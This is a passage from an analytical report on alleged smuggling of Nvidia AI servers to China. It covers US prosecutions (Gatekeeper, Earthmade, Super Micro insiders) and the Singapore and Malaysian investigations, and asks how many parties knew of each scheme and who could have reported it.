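The staff in Hong Kong and Shenzhen paid for the goods, organised the labels and were waiting for delivery. Two senior employees of Yuan's parent company in Beijing, whom Fox also calls co-conspirators, helped with the recovery and discussed what to tell BIS. Prosecutors have charged three people, but none of these five. The five knew the most about the scheme, but they had the least reason to fear an American court because they were outside the United States.

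The separate batch consisted of 85 A100 GPUs worth about $663,000. A Singapore company bought them from a Massachusetts retailer, and they were shipped under the name of a Colorado shell company. They were kept for some time in Yuan's Virginia office before a trucking company headquartered in Shenzhen took them to a New Jersey warehouse. The papers first listed the recipient as a German company, which one of the co-conspirators had registered using his Chinese passport, and then as a company in Taipei. At least eight firms took part in fact or on paper, including the freight forwarder that booked the flight.

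Hsu's first shipment was worth sixteen times as much and seems to have needed fewer. Agents tracked the 85 chips closely from Virginia onwards, so better records may explain some of the difference. But the smaller load went out after two seizures, when the smugglers had much more to hide.

An employee of Yuan's company told agents on 28 May that the chips were in the office. He followed an instruction to cut off the Nvidia labels and then gave them to the agents. According to Fox, agents had approached him first, and he wasn't helping in return for money or a lighter sentence. He was seeking permanent residence in the United States, which gave him reason to stay on good terms with the government. His case isn't quite defection, because he didn't approach the agents himself, and it isn't cooperation after arrest either.

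#### How the case came to light, and where it stands

BIS was suspicious of Hsu's goods by February 2025, when it stopped them in Atlanta. The breakthrough in New Jersey came on about 10 May, when agents received information about pallets of GPUs going to China. Fox and O'Neill don't identify the source. In an interview the same day, the warehouse company's representative told agents that 14 pallets were in New Jersey and 26 more were on the way. The representative may well have been the source, but it is unclear who contacted whom.

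Erich Grunewald of IAPS told The Wire China that someone had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart", but the outlet wrote that it wasn't clear who had tipped off the agents. If the representative volunteered the information, an outsider exposed the New Jersey operation after seeing the word "Nvidia" on goods with no description. The representative deserves less credit if agents were already asking questions.

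According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026 and faced up to ten years in prison. Gong and Yuan were due to stand trial on 15 June 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House records about the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. The defence hoped these would help prove a client's innocence. Prosecutors replied that the sales were still unlicensed at the time of the alleged offences.

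Hoyt withdrew the demand on the evening of 15 June in an order that also delayed the trial, which then had no announced date, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The dispute was over what prosecutors had to disclose, not whether to exclude evidence. EconoTimes doesn't say which of its five cases had key evidence excluded, or why.

### Earthmade Computer

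The largest of the three cases has only one defendant. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced on 1 October that agents had arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports the indictment's allegation that in 2023 and 2024, Lui and unnamed co-conspirators bought the servers through Earthmade, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about who would use them, and re-exported them to China.

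In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each, and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. At that price, $300 million would buy more than a thousand servers, or about forty orders of this size. A reseller can place forty such orders without hiring anyone who needs to know where the servers are going, especially if his business already buys servers.

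Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods and have no reason to buy them. These two may have been front companies, or they may have forwarded the real buyer's money as well as the cargo. Someone at each company probably knew the arrangement was unusual, and a bank employee in either country could have asked why freight firms were sending a computer reseller an average of nearly $18 million a month.

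Under the counting rules used for Tampa, the scheme needed at least eleven parties, or ten if one of the shipping companies also carried the goods: Lui with his company, two co-conspirators, a supplier, the two shipping companies, a buyer in China, two banks and two carriers. Lui, the co-conspirators and the buyer probably knew about the diversion, but nothing in Kovar's account suggests that the supplier did. Prosecutors haven't said who made the servers.

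One of the co-conspirators later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. Kovar doesn't explain what prompted the disclosure or whether American investigators learned of it at the time, so it's unclear whether it started the case. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI thanked "private sector" partners for their help, which could mean that a supplier or bank had passed on information, or could be a routine courtesy. Rozhavsky also alleged that Lui had sold the equipment to the Chinese government. As of the October reports, Lui had been charged but not convicted. The maximum sentence on each count is the same as in the Tampa case.

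### How the number of parties grows with volume

The number of people who know about the smuggling rises almost in proportion to the number of chips when couriers carry them, but much more slowly when they go by freight, because repeating an existing freight arrangement is mostly enough to fill another order. Two people at ALX allegedly handled at least 21 shipments, and Lui's alleged business was worth many times Hsu's first sale, with no sign that it needed many times as many people. In both cases, one or two people in the United States bought the goods and handled the paperwork, and someone in Southeast Asia sent them on.

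Obstacles seem to add more people to a smuggling network than larger shipments do. Hsu's first shipment got through with one false story to Lenovo. After the Atlanta seizure, the network needed people to print and apply labels, warehouses where they could work, and another shell company. After the New Jersey seizure, it needed inspectors, trucks, a lawyer and someone to invent a new account of the purchase for BIS. The order of events supports this explanation, but this is only one case. Fortune Global might have wanted a relabelling crew for its larger orders even if nobody had stopped the goods in Atlanta.

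More orders mean more end-user statements for suppliers to check, more customs filings and larger payments through the same banks. A network can grow this way without adding new parties, but the ones it deceives get more chances to notice something, as when one forwarder handles forty loads. Large volumes can also come from many small networks. Grunewald thinks a good number of smugglers are opportunists with a legitimate trading company who discover how much they can earn by reselling GPUs. Ten such traders might together move as many chips as one large ring without knowing about one another.

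The table compares the three prosecutions. For ALX and Earthmade, the number of firms is a minimum that counts the defendant's company, a supplier, two firms in Southeast Asia and a buyer. For Gatekeeper, it counts every firm that Fox and O'Neill gave its own label in the two complaints, including some that were probably deceived.

| Case | People charged | Firms involved | Value | Value per person charged |
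|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | 2 | At least 5 | Tens of millions of dollars | At least about $10 million |
| Operation Gatekeeper | 3, plus Hao Global | At least 16 | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | About $53 million |
| Earthmade Computer | 1 | At least 5 | More than $300 million | More than $300 million |

If the allegations are true, the last column shows how much equipment a few people in the United States can move, but it is a poor measure of how many people knew. Counting the five co-conspirators whom Fox describes but prosecutors haven't charged lowers the Gatekeeper figure from $53 million to $20 million a person. Counting two co-conspirators along with Lui lowers the Earthmade figure to about $100 million a person.

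The value of the GPUs in the Gatekeeper case is also uncertain. Hsu initially agreed to buy $160 million of GPUs, but the complaints document only "at least $60 million" in purchases from Lenovo. The goods BIS detained in New Jersey were worth about $30.3 million, and some came from other sellers. The local news site Covering Katy treats Gong and Yuan as defendants in separate schemes involving those goods. On that reading, Hsu's figure is $160 million and theirs is about $15 million each.

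All three networks were caught, so comparing them gives only limited evidence about the risk of involving more people. A reseller who worked with one partner, shipped for two years and then stopped without being caught would not appear in the table. If small networks escape detection more often, the typical successful diversion involves fewer knowing parties than these cases suggest.

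## Chains through Singapore and Malaysia

Hsu, Lui and the owners of ALX bought their servers in the United States, so American agents could examine the sales records, warehouses and export papers. Other networks buy through a company in Singapore and move the goods to Malaysia. The evidence is then spread across three or four countries, and each firm and government holds only part of it.

In a hypothetical case, a supplier in Texas sells servers to a cloud company in Singapore, which signs an end-user statement promising to keep them for its own use. A freight forwarder takes them to Malaysia, and a Malaysian firm flies them to Hong Kong. The supplier knows what the buyer promised. The forwarder knows that the servers went to Malaysia, but this looks normal because a Singapore cloud company may well rent space in a Malaysian data centre. The Malaysian firm knows about the flight but may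 never have heard of the promise. The diversion becomes obvious only when someone compares the end-user statement, held in Texas, with the flight booking, held in Malaysia.

Split knowledge means that people take part in a scheme without knowing enough about it to expose it. In a chain of ten firms, a witness at each firm may know about only one leg of the route, and only the organisers need to know all of it.

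Invoices and goods can also go to different countries. Mothership's *3 men, aged 40-51, charged with fraud in S'pore* (2025) notes that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarterly figures. Yet a Singapore minister told Parliament that same month that products physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent. Nvidia said the Singapore revenue did not indicate diversion to China, and companies often have innocent reasons to pay bills through a regional office. But Singapore's customs officers had no chance to inspect most of these goods.

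### The Singapore prosecution

On 26 February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service raided 22 locations and arrested nine people as part of an investigation into 22 people and companies. The next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, the chief executive and chief operating officer of Aperia Cloud Services, and Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

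Two weeks later, prosecutors told the court that about US$250 million was at stake in Wei's and Woon's cases and US$140 million in Li's (Devaraj, 2025, *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*), a total of about US$390 million. The prosecutors also believed that Wei had received an eight-figure dividend, and Woon a seven-figure bonus, from a company involved in the case.

Police charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, on 2 April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July they added charges against all four people and charged companies for the first time: Luxuriate Your Life and the three Aperia firms (Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II)).

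The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers. Each of the three faces eight fraud charges, and the companies face eight in total. Li allegedly lied to Super Micro twice in November 2023, claiming that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that it would keep the servers and rent them out. A claim like this would help a smuggler because it explains in advance why other people will be using the servers.

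Li faces three more charges. One is for knowingly taking part in running Luxuriate Your Life for a fraudulent purpose. Another is for abetting unauthorised access to a different company's bank account. The third is for abetting the director of another company in failing to use "reasonable diligence" in his duties, which carries up to 12 months in prison. That charge would fit a nominee director who signs whatever he is given, though the police announcement doesn't name the director or call him a nominee.

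The money-laundering charges cover part of the trail that ran through Singapore. Wei allegedly put about S$38 million (roughly US$28 million) of criminal proceeds into a house that police value at S$55 million and have barred him from selling. His lawyers say that he and the three Aperia companies will contest every charge (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The lawyers describe the purchases as commercial transactions that had to comply with several countries' rules at a time of "regulatory flux".

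On 13 November 2026 police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the two firms allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and that Shi faces one charge per transaction. The article calls the offence both fraud and money laundering. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes it as consenting to money laundering by the two companies. The maximum sentence of ten years per charge matches the laundering offence.

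If those 917 servers account for the whole US$250 million, they cost about $273,000 each, close to the $280,000 that Lui allegedly paid in the Earthmade case. Police haven't linked the two figures, so the similarity may be a coincidence. With Shi, the total charged rose to five people and six companies, and none had been convicted as of that report.

### Why the charge is fraud

Nobody in the case is charged with breaking American export rules on chips, which are unilateral. Singapore's foreign minister told Parliament that the country enforces multilateral export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones (Chua, 2025, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*).

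Lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime in Singapore regardless of US export rules. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, explained in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) that a person commits fraud by making false statements that induce someone to act as they otherwise wouldn't have. Dell would presumably have refused to sell if it had known that Aperia was not the real user. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, the same prison term as for violating ECRA in the United States.

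This choice makes the case much easier to prove. Prosecutors need to show that the end-user claim was false and dishonest, which they can do without tracing any servers to China. They may not need to show that the servers held Nvidia chips either. In March 2025, Shanmugam said only that the servers "may contain" them. Aperia's alleged sales to Superphi would be strong evidence by themselves, because a company that sells 917 servers isn't their end user.

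The drawback is that a trial could end in convictions without anyone establishing where the servers went. A defendant can plead guilty to lying to Dell without naming a buyer in China.

Shanmugam also spoke of inaccurate customs declarations, which would have deceived Singapore's own agencies. But all the fraud charges police have announced since then concern statements to suppliers. Customs opened a parallel inquiry under its own laws at the time of the raids.

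### The anonymous tip

The investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, that were going to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown destination. Shanmugam said that the tip did not come from any country or "sovereign entity", that the United States had made no request, and that Singapore had acted on its own.

It isn't clear how anyone could be sure that an anonymous message did not come from a government. Shanmugam may have meant only that no government had officially sent one, or the police may know more about the sender than they have published.

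The public description fits many possible senders. An employee who saw the orders, a forwarder who booked the trucks or a competitor who had lost a sale could have known that servers were leaving for Malaysia. The description is vague about where the servers finally went, which suggests that the sender saw the Singapore leg and guessed the rest. But the minister may have left out details to protect the source.

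The sender's information was enough for police to act on. Police say they opened the investigation in February 2025, which means they raided 22 locations less than four weeks later. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had startled investors with a cheap model in January, and Bloomberg had reported that American officials were investigating whether it got Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Someone who had kept quiet about odd shipments might have decided then that they were worth reporting.

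Where the servers went after Malaysia is still not publicly known. Shanmugam said in 2025 that there was some basis for assuming they had gone elsewhere, but he declined to speculate. He said Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information because "we have no visibility beyond our borders."

### Counting the parties

Police investigated the Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life together, but Li is not accused of working with the Aperia officers in any of the announced charges. The table therefore shows them as two chains. It follows the same conventions as for Tampa, and each company is counted together with the people who ran it.

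| Role | Aperia chain, fewest possible | Luxuriate Your Life chain, fewest possible | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers or controller | 3 (Wei, Woon, Lim) | 1 (Li) | That the end-user claims were false, as charged |
| Next buyer | 1 (Shi, with his two firms) | Not known | Had reason to believe the servers came from a fraud, as charged |
| Nominees and other helpers | Not known | 1 | Unclear |
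| Suppliers | 3 (Dell, Super Micro, Asus) | 1 (Super Micro) | Deceived, as charged |
| Recipient in Malaysia | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| Carriers | 2 | 2 | Probably deceived |
| Banks | 2 | 2 | Probably deceived |
| Total | 12 | 8 | |

The lower figures count the people charged, four in the Aperia chain and one in Li's. The upper figures are at least 12 and 8. If the servers went on from Malaysia, each chain needed at least one more carrier and one more buyer, which would raise the upper figures to 14 and 10. The count for Li's chain includes one helper, but there could easily be three, since prosecutors have mentioned a director, a person who used the bank account and a nominee shareholder without saying whether any of them are the same person.

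The police's list of 22 suspects is hard to compare with these totals because it counts companies separately from the people who run them and leaves out suppliers, banks and carriers that aren't under suspicion.

The charges don't allege that anyone knew where the servers were going. Prosecutors have alleged only that Wei, Woon, Lim and Li knew the declared user was false, and Wei could be guilty of everything in his charges without knowing where the servers ended up. The allegation against Shi implies even less knowledge. Police say he had "reasonable grounds to believe" the servers were the proceeds of fraud, which can be true of someone who never drew that conclusion. Some of these people probably knew more than is alleged, but if the organisers kept the route from them, even a full confession would get investigators no further than the next buyer.

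### What each link could see

The Aperia officers were in the best position to expose their part of the chain, because they knew what they had told the suppliers and who was paying for the servers. An accountant in the same office might have noticed that an invoice to Superphi for 20 servers contradicted Aperia's promise to use them itself, but the promises to suppliers may have stayed with sales staff and management. Anyone who saw both documents could have gone to the Commercial Affairs Department, the police unit for financial crime, or to the supplier's compliance team. BIS also takes tips from abroad.

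A nominee director sees the papers that have his name on them. The director in Li's case could presumably have asked for bank statements and contracts, and the law expected him to take that sort of interest. He might have learned that large sums were passing through a business with no obvious need for them, and he could then have told the police or resigned. He was less likely to learn about the servers, let alone where they were going.

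Loyalty may have kept others near Li quiet, since the people who can see most of a scheme are often those its organiser chose because he trusted them. Prosecutors told the court that investigators had found a close association between Li, his wife and a nominee shareholder of a company in the case. They cited this as a reason to keep Li in custody, because the three might collude, according to Chua. Li's wife was also a person of interest to the investigators.

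Li's payments allegedly went through another company's account at OCBC, a Singapore bank. Bank staff could have noticed that the sums or the counterparties did not fit that company's business, and reported the transactions to the police as possible money laundering. The connection with AI chips would have emerged only if an investigator followed the money to a server maker.

The firms that moved the goods saw even less that looked odd. A carrier taking servers from the supplier to Singapore delivered them to the declared buyer, as the papers required. The next forwarder took them to Malaysia, where a cloud company might really want them. If a third forwarder then booked them on a flight to Hong Kong, it knew the most damaging fact in the chain. It could have told Malaysian customs, but Malaysia had no permit rule for such chips until July 2025, so officials might not have seen an offence.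 BIS would have been interested, but a forwarding clerk in Kuala Lumpur has little reason to know about BIS.

A data centre landlord is the only party in the chain that can check whether the servers are still there. Idle space, a drop in power use and technicians wheeling machines out are all hard to hide from the building's owner. But Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose their end users (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A landlord that is also an Nvidia cloud partner has to give Nvidia some information about its customers. Other landlords could have reported a suspicion to the trade ministry, but they would have risked losing a tenant over what might have been an ordinary removal.

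The suppliers had the promises in writing, along with the order history and serial numbers. Super Micro was better placed than Dell or Asus to notice a problem, because it allegedly heard false claims from both Aperia and Li. The name Luxuriate Your Life might also have made a salesperson question the company's plan to lease out servers, as Janford Realtor's name might have raised questions in Tampa. A supplier that suspects a false statement can ask to see the machines at their declared address, stop selling and inform BIS. The Singapore charges treat all three suppliers as deceived, but they leave open what individual salespeople suspected.

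Server makers deal with the buyer, as the Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* notes, so Nvidia was one step further removed from the buyer. For such sales, Nvidia learns who the end user is mostly from the server maker, which may be repeating a lie.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) opened an inquiry on the day of Shanmugam's press conference, according to The Star's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore* (2025). In July 2025 the government began requiring a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law, to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country, including chips only passing through.

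Forwarders can ask for the document the rule requires before booking a flight, and informants can report a breach of the rule as a Malaysian offence. The purchases in the Singapore charges ended in February 2025, before the rule was introduced, so it could apply to that case only if some of the servers were still in Malaysia that summer.

AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that chip imports still need no permit. MITI therefore has permit records of lawfully exported chips but not of imported ones. To work out how many chips should be in the country, it has to ask customs for its records, which depend on what importers declared. Making a false customs declaration about such goods is a serious offence in Malaysia, but officials have to suspect one before they can investigate it.

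The 2025 inquiry has so far produced no public answer about where the Singapore servers went. On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said it was checking with customs whether Megaspeed's and Speedmatrix's chips had left the country. It also said its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring, and that it had not cleared anyone through them.

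By 19 November, Malaysia had widened the check into a review of AI chip shipments with customs and enforcement agencies, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). The new American licence rule took effect the same day. The government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects of Washington's requirements once it officially received them, according to *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026).

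Singapore needed Malaysian records to find out whether the servers had moved on, but Malaysia, going by Johari's first answer, was waiting for evidence or a request before it looked. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November that neither Singapore nor the United States had formally asked for anything, whereas Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information. These statements can both be true if Singapore asked informally, or asked about Aperia's servers and not Megaspeed's. Twenty months passed without a public finding on the most important question, whether the servers had left Malaysia.

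### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia hardware and installed servers in Malaysian data centres through Speedmatrix. American officials suspect it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. No prosecutor had charged it as of late November 2026.

The American inquiry began in 2024, when the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for possible chip diversion, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents then carried out a check at Megaspeed alongside Singaporean officers and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department has since taken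 the lead in a criminal investigation.

Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, as part of the inquiry that led to the Aperia charges. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that Singapore first learned of American interest in the company on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS check. For about four months, then, both governments were investigating Megaspeed, and Singapore, at least, did not know about the other investigation.

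According to the ministry, companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. They could not tell from the declarations alone and needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up.

Those records were outside Singapore and hard to get. The ministry says that Super Micro gave police only limited cooperation, and that Singapore asked the American authorities for help on 7 July 2025 and has repeated the request several times since September without receiving much. Super Micro says it cooperated, which Singapore's account contradicts (Prior, 2026, *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims*). American prosecutors may have had good reasons to hold back material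 from a live criminal case.

In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

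Police could check Aperia's promise to its suppliers against its alleged sales to Superphi, a company whose director they could charge in Singapore. Megaspeed's declarations, by contrast, were about what would happen to servers in Malaysia, so any evidence that could prove them false was abroad. A lie is much easier to prosecute when investigators can check it against documents in the same country, but other differences between the cases may matter as much, and Megaspeed's declarations may have been true.

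Most of these details became public only in November 2026. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for anything covered by American export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion and does not say that one occurred, since a listing needs much less proof than a conviction.

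Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his government was still looking into whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's laws (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Singapore and the United States had agreed earlier that month to keep discussing the case (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026).

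CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A good census would avoid much of the problem of split knowledge, because investigators who found every chip where it should be would not need to trace its route. They would have to compare the serial numbers with sales records from Nvidia and the server makers, since Megaspeed's own list could omit missing chips. They would also have to check that the machines worked, because smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly showed inspectors dummies.

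## Schemes with insiders at the server maker and the chip designer

Super Micro is one of the deceived suppliers in the Singapore case. Prosecutors in New York and Taiwan have since brought two cases alleging that people at Super Micro helped deceive their own company. The Taiwanese prosecutors also accuse a manager at Nvidia.

A sales executive at a server maker can find out what its compliance team will check, while an outsider who lies to the company has to guess. The executive may know what size of order prompts a review, when the auditors will travel and who can release a shipment they have stopped. His colleagues will also usually trust his word about a customer more than a stranger's. But he is a risk to the others in the scheme, because he could confess and his messages may be on computers his employer can search.

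Super Micro's compliance team tried to stop the diversion, as MilliporeSigma's compliance officers had done in Florida, but it was up against Wally Liaw, who was far more senior than the helper paid in gift cards in the Florida case. Liaw had founded the company more than thirty years earlier with its chief executive and the chief executive's wife, and all three sat on the board. An employee who suspected him would have had to report him to people who had known him for decades.

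### United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a director of Super Micro and its head of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors charged each man with conspiring to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Sun has pleaded guilty, but what follows is still an allegation against Liaw and Chang.

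The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* outlines the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes before they left for China.

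In this case, the supplier's own executives allegedly told the buyer what to order, then helped it write the false documents that their colleagues would check. In the other American cases, a buyer or reseller made up the story told to the supplier. The stop in Taiwan would have looked to customs officers like an ordinary transfer of a manufacturer's products between its own sites.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors haven't said how much of that reached China in total, but they allege that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers did between late April and mid-May 2025. That would be about 1,800 servers at the roughly $280,000 that Lui allegedly paid for each one in the Earthmade case. The true number may be lower, because some of Company-1's servers contained the newer and more expensive B200.

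People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Company-1 is OBON, a Bangkok firm, and that some of the servers allegedly went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. American authorities haven't publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies having any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reporters could not reach OBON, whose listed phone number no longer worked.

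OBON's connections may have helped it look like a real customer. In May 2024 it announced that it would install Nvidia servers in a small Bangkok data centre and launch Siam AI, which became Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI says it complies with American export law, and its chief executive, who previously ran OBON, says it had no part in any smuggling. The announcement would have given a salesperson who read it fairly good reason to believe that OBON wanted AI servers, but much weaker reason to believe that the firm had room for $2.5 billion worth of them.

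### The times it nearly failed

#### October 2024: a pause and an audit

By the quarter ending June 2024, Company-1 was bringing Super Micro nearly $100 million in revenue. Sales had grown so fast that Super Micro audited Company-1 in October and paused shipments to it. Unlike the compliance team, Liaw, Chang, Sun, the brokers and Company-1's executives allegedly knew where the servers were going.

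The team had noticed a real warning sign, but two of the people trying to reassure it were allegedly in the scheme. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment, describes Liaw and Chang taking steps to get holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. It isn't clear which audit the leases were for. A lease normally names a landlord, so calling the landlord or visiting the building might have exposed a false one.

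Super Micro had another opportunity to detect the alleged scheme in the same year, after the accounting firm EY resigned in the middle of auditing its books. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that a board member then led an inquiry, which reviewed 11 export transactions. It found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. If the indictment is right, the scheme was running at the time, and one of the people who knew about it was on the same board. Gerut doesn't say whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1. A sample that small could easily have missed the scheme, and a review of paperwork might not have caught it anyway, because the scheme allegedly relied on falsified paperwork.

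#### April 2025: a pause and a rush

The compliance team stopped shipments to Company-1 again in April 2025 but quickly lifted the hold. The $510 million worth of servers went to China in the weeks starting in late April. The people who knew what was happening were the same as in October, and the compliance team was again deceived.

People outside the company could have seen some of this in import records. Bloomberg found that records compiled by Big Trade Data, a commercial service, show OBON's imports of AI servers falling steeply around the October pause and rising steeply in April and May. The timing matches the dates in the indictment, which supports the identification of OBON as Company-1. But a Thai official or a rival who saw the records that spring would have had an innocent explanation for the rise, because the AI Diffusion Rule was about to require permits for sales to Thailand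 and honest buyers also had reason to hurry.

#### August 2025: 2,107 servers

In August 2025 the compliance team ordered another review, and its auditors counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies, and that the defendants staged thousands of these non-working replicas to fool the team.

One of the auditors wasn't at the count and was staying with the buyer. Company-1 also paid for off-site entertainment for one of the auditors during the visit. Nonpro Archive's summary says Chang worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Prosecutors haven't charged any auditor. A friendly auditor might have knowingly taken part, but he could also have been lazy or flattered and suspected nothing.

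Even if all 2,107 servers had been real, they would have been worth about $590 million at $280,000 each, less than a quarter of what Company-1 allegedly bought over the two years. The auditors may have been checking only some of the orders or sites, and Company-1 could have claimed that the rest were running elsewhere. But anyone who compared the count with the sales ledger would at least have known to ask where the other servers were. Switching on a few machines would have been a better test, because the dummies did not work.

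By this stage the scheme had created new witnesses, including the people who made the replicas and those who took them to the warehouses. The makers may have thought they were producing display models. Warehouse staff who had watched the real servers leave and the replicas arrive would have had more trouble finding an innocent explanation. They could have called Super Micro, whose name was on the boxes.

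#### Days later: the BIS hold

Several days after the audit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The request was still in force when prosecutors brought charges seven months later, so it seems to have ended the supply. Super Micro's own pauses lasted only until somebody inside the company lifted them, and Liaw and Chang had no such influence over BIS.

Prosecutors haven't explained what prompted the request. The timing suggests that someone at Super Micro passed on doubts about the audit, or that BIS was already investigating and wanted to see how the audit turned out, though it could be a coincidence. Everyone who learned of the hold knew that the government was interested in Company-1. For a junior employee there who had kept quiet, this was probably the best moment to come forward, because investigators still needed to know where the servers had gone. No published account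 of the case mentions an employee who did so.

#### December 2025: the inspection

BIS then arranged its own inspection of Company-1's servers. On 18 December 2025, just before the visit, warehouse surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a man prosecutors call Broker-1 preparing some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. EconoTimes adds that Sun answered questions at the inspection while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. He also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

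They meant to deceive the officer, but it's doubtful that they did. BIS had been suspicious enough to stop the shipments four months before the inspection, and three months after it prosecutors had both an indictment and the recording. Prosecutors haven't said who supplied the recording. Whoever controlled the cameras could have exposed the fraud that night. If a real lawyer for the buyer was there, the lawyer could also have asked who the assistant was.

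Between them, the compliance team and BIS stopped the shipments three times because something looked wrong. As far as is publicly known, no one who knew the truth about the scheme reported it in about two years.

### Sun's plea and the case against Liaw

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that Liaw was free on a $5 million bond. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, one more than he had faced in March. The added count was conspiracy to obstruct justice, which would fit his part in the December inspection.

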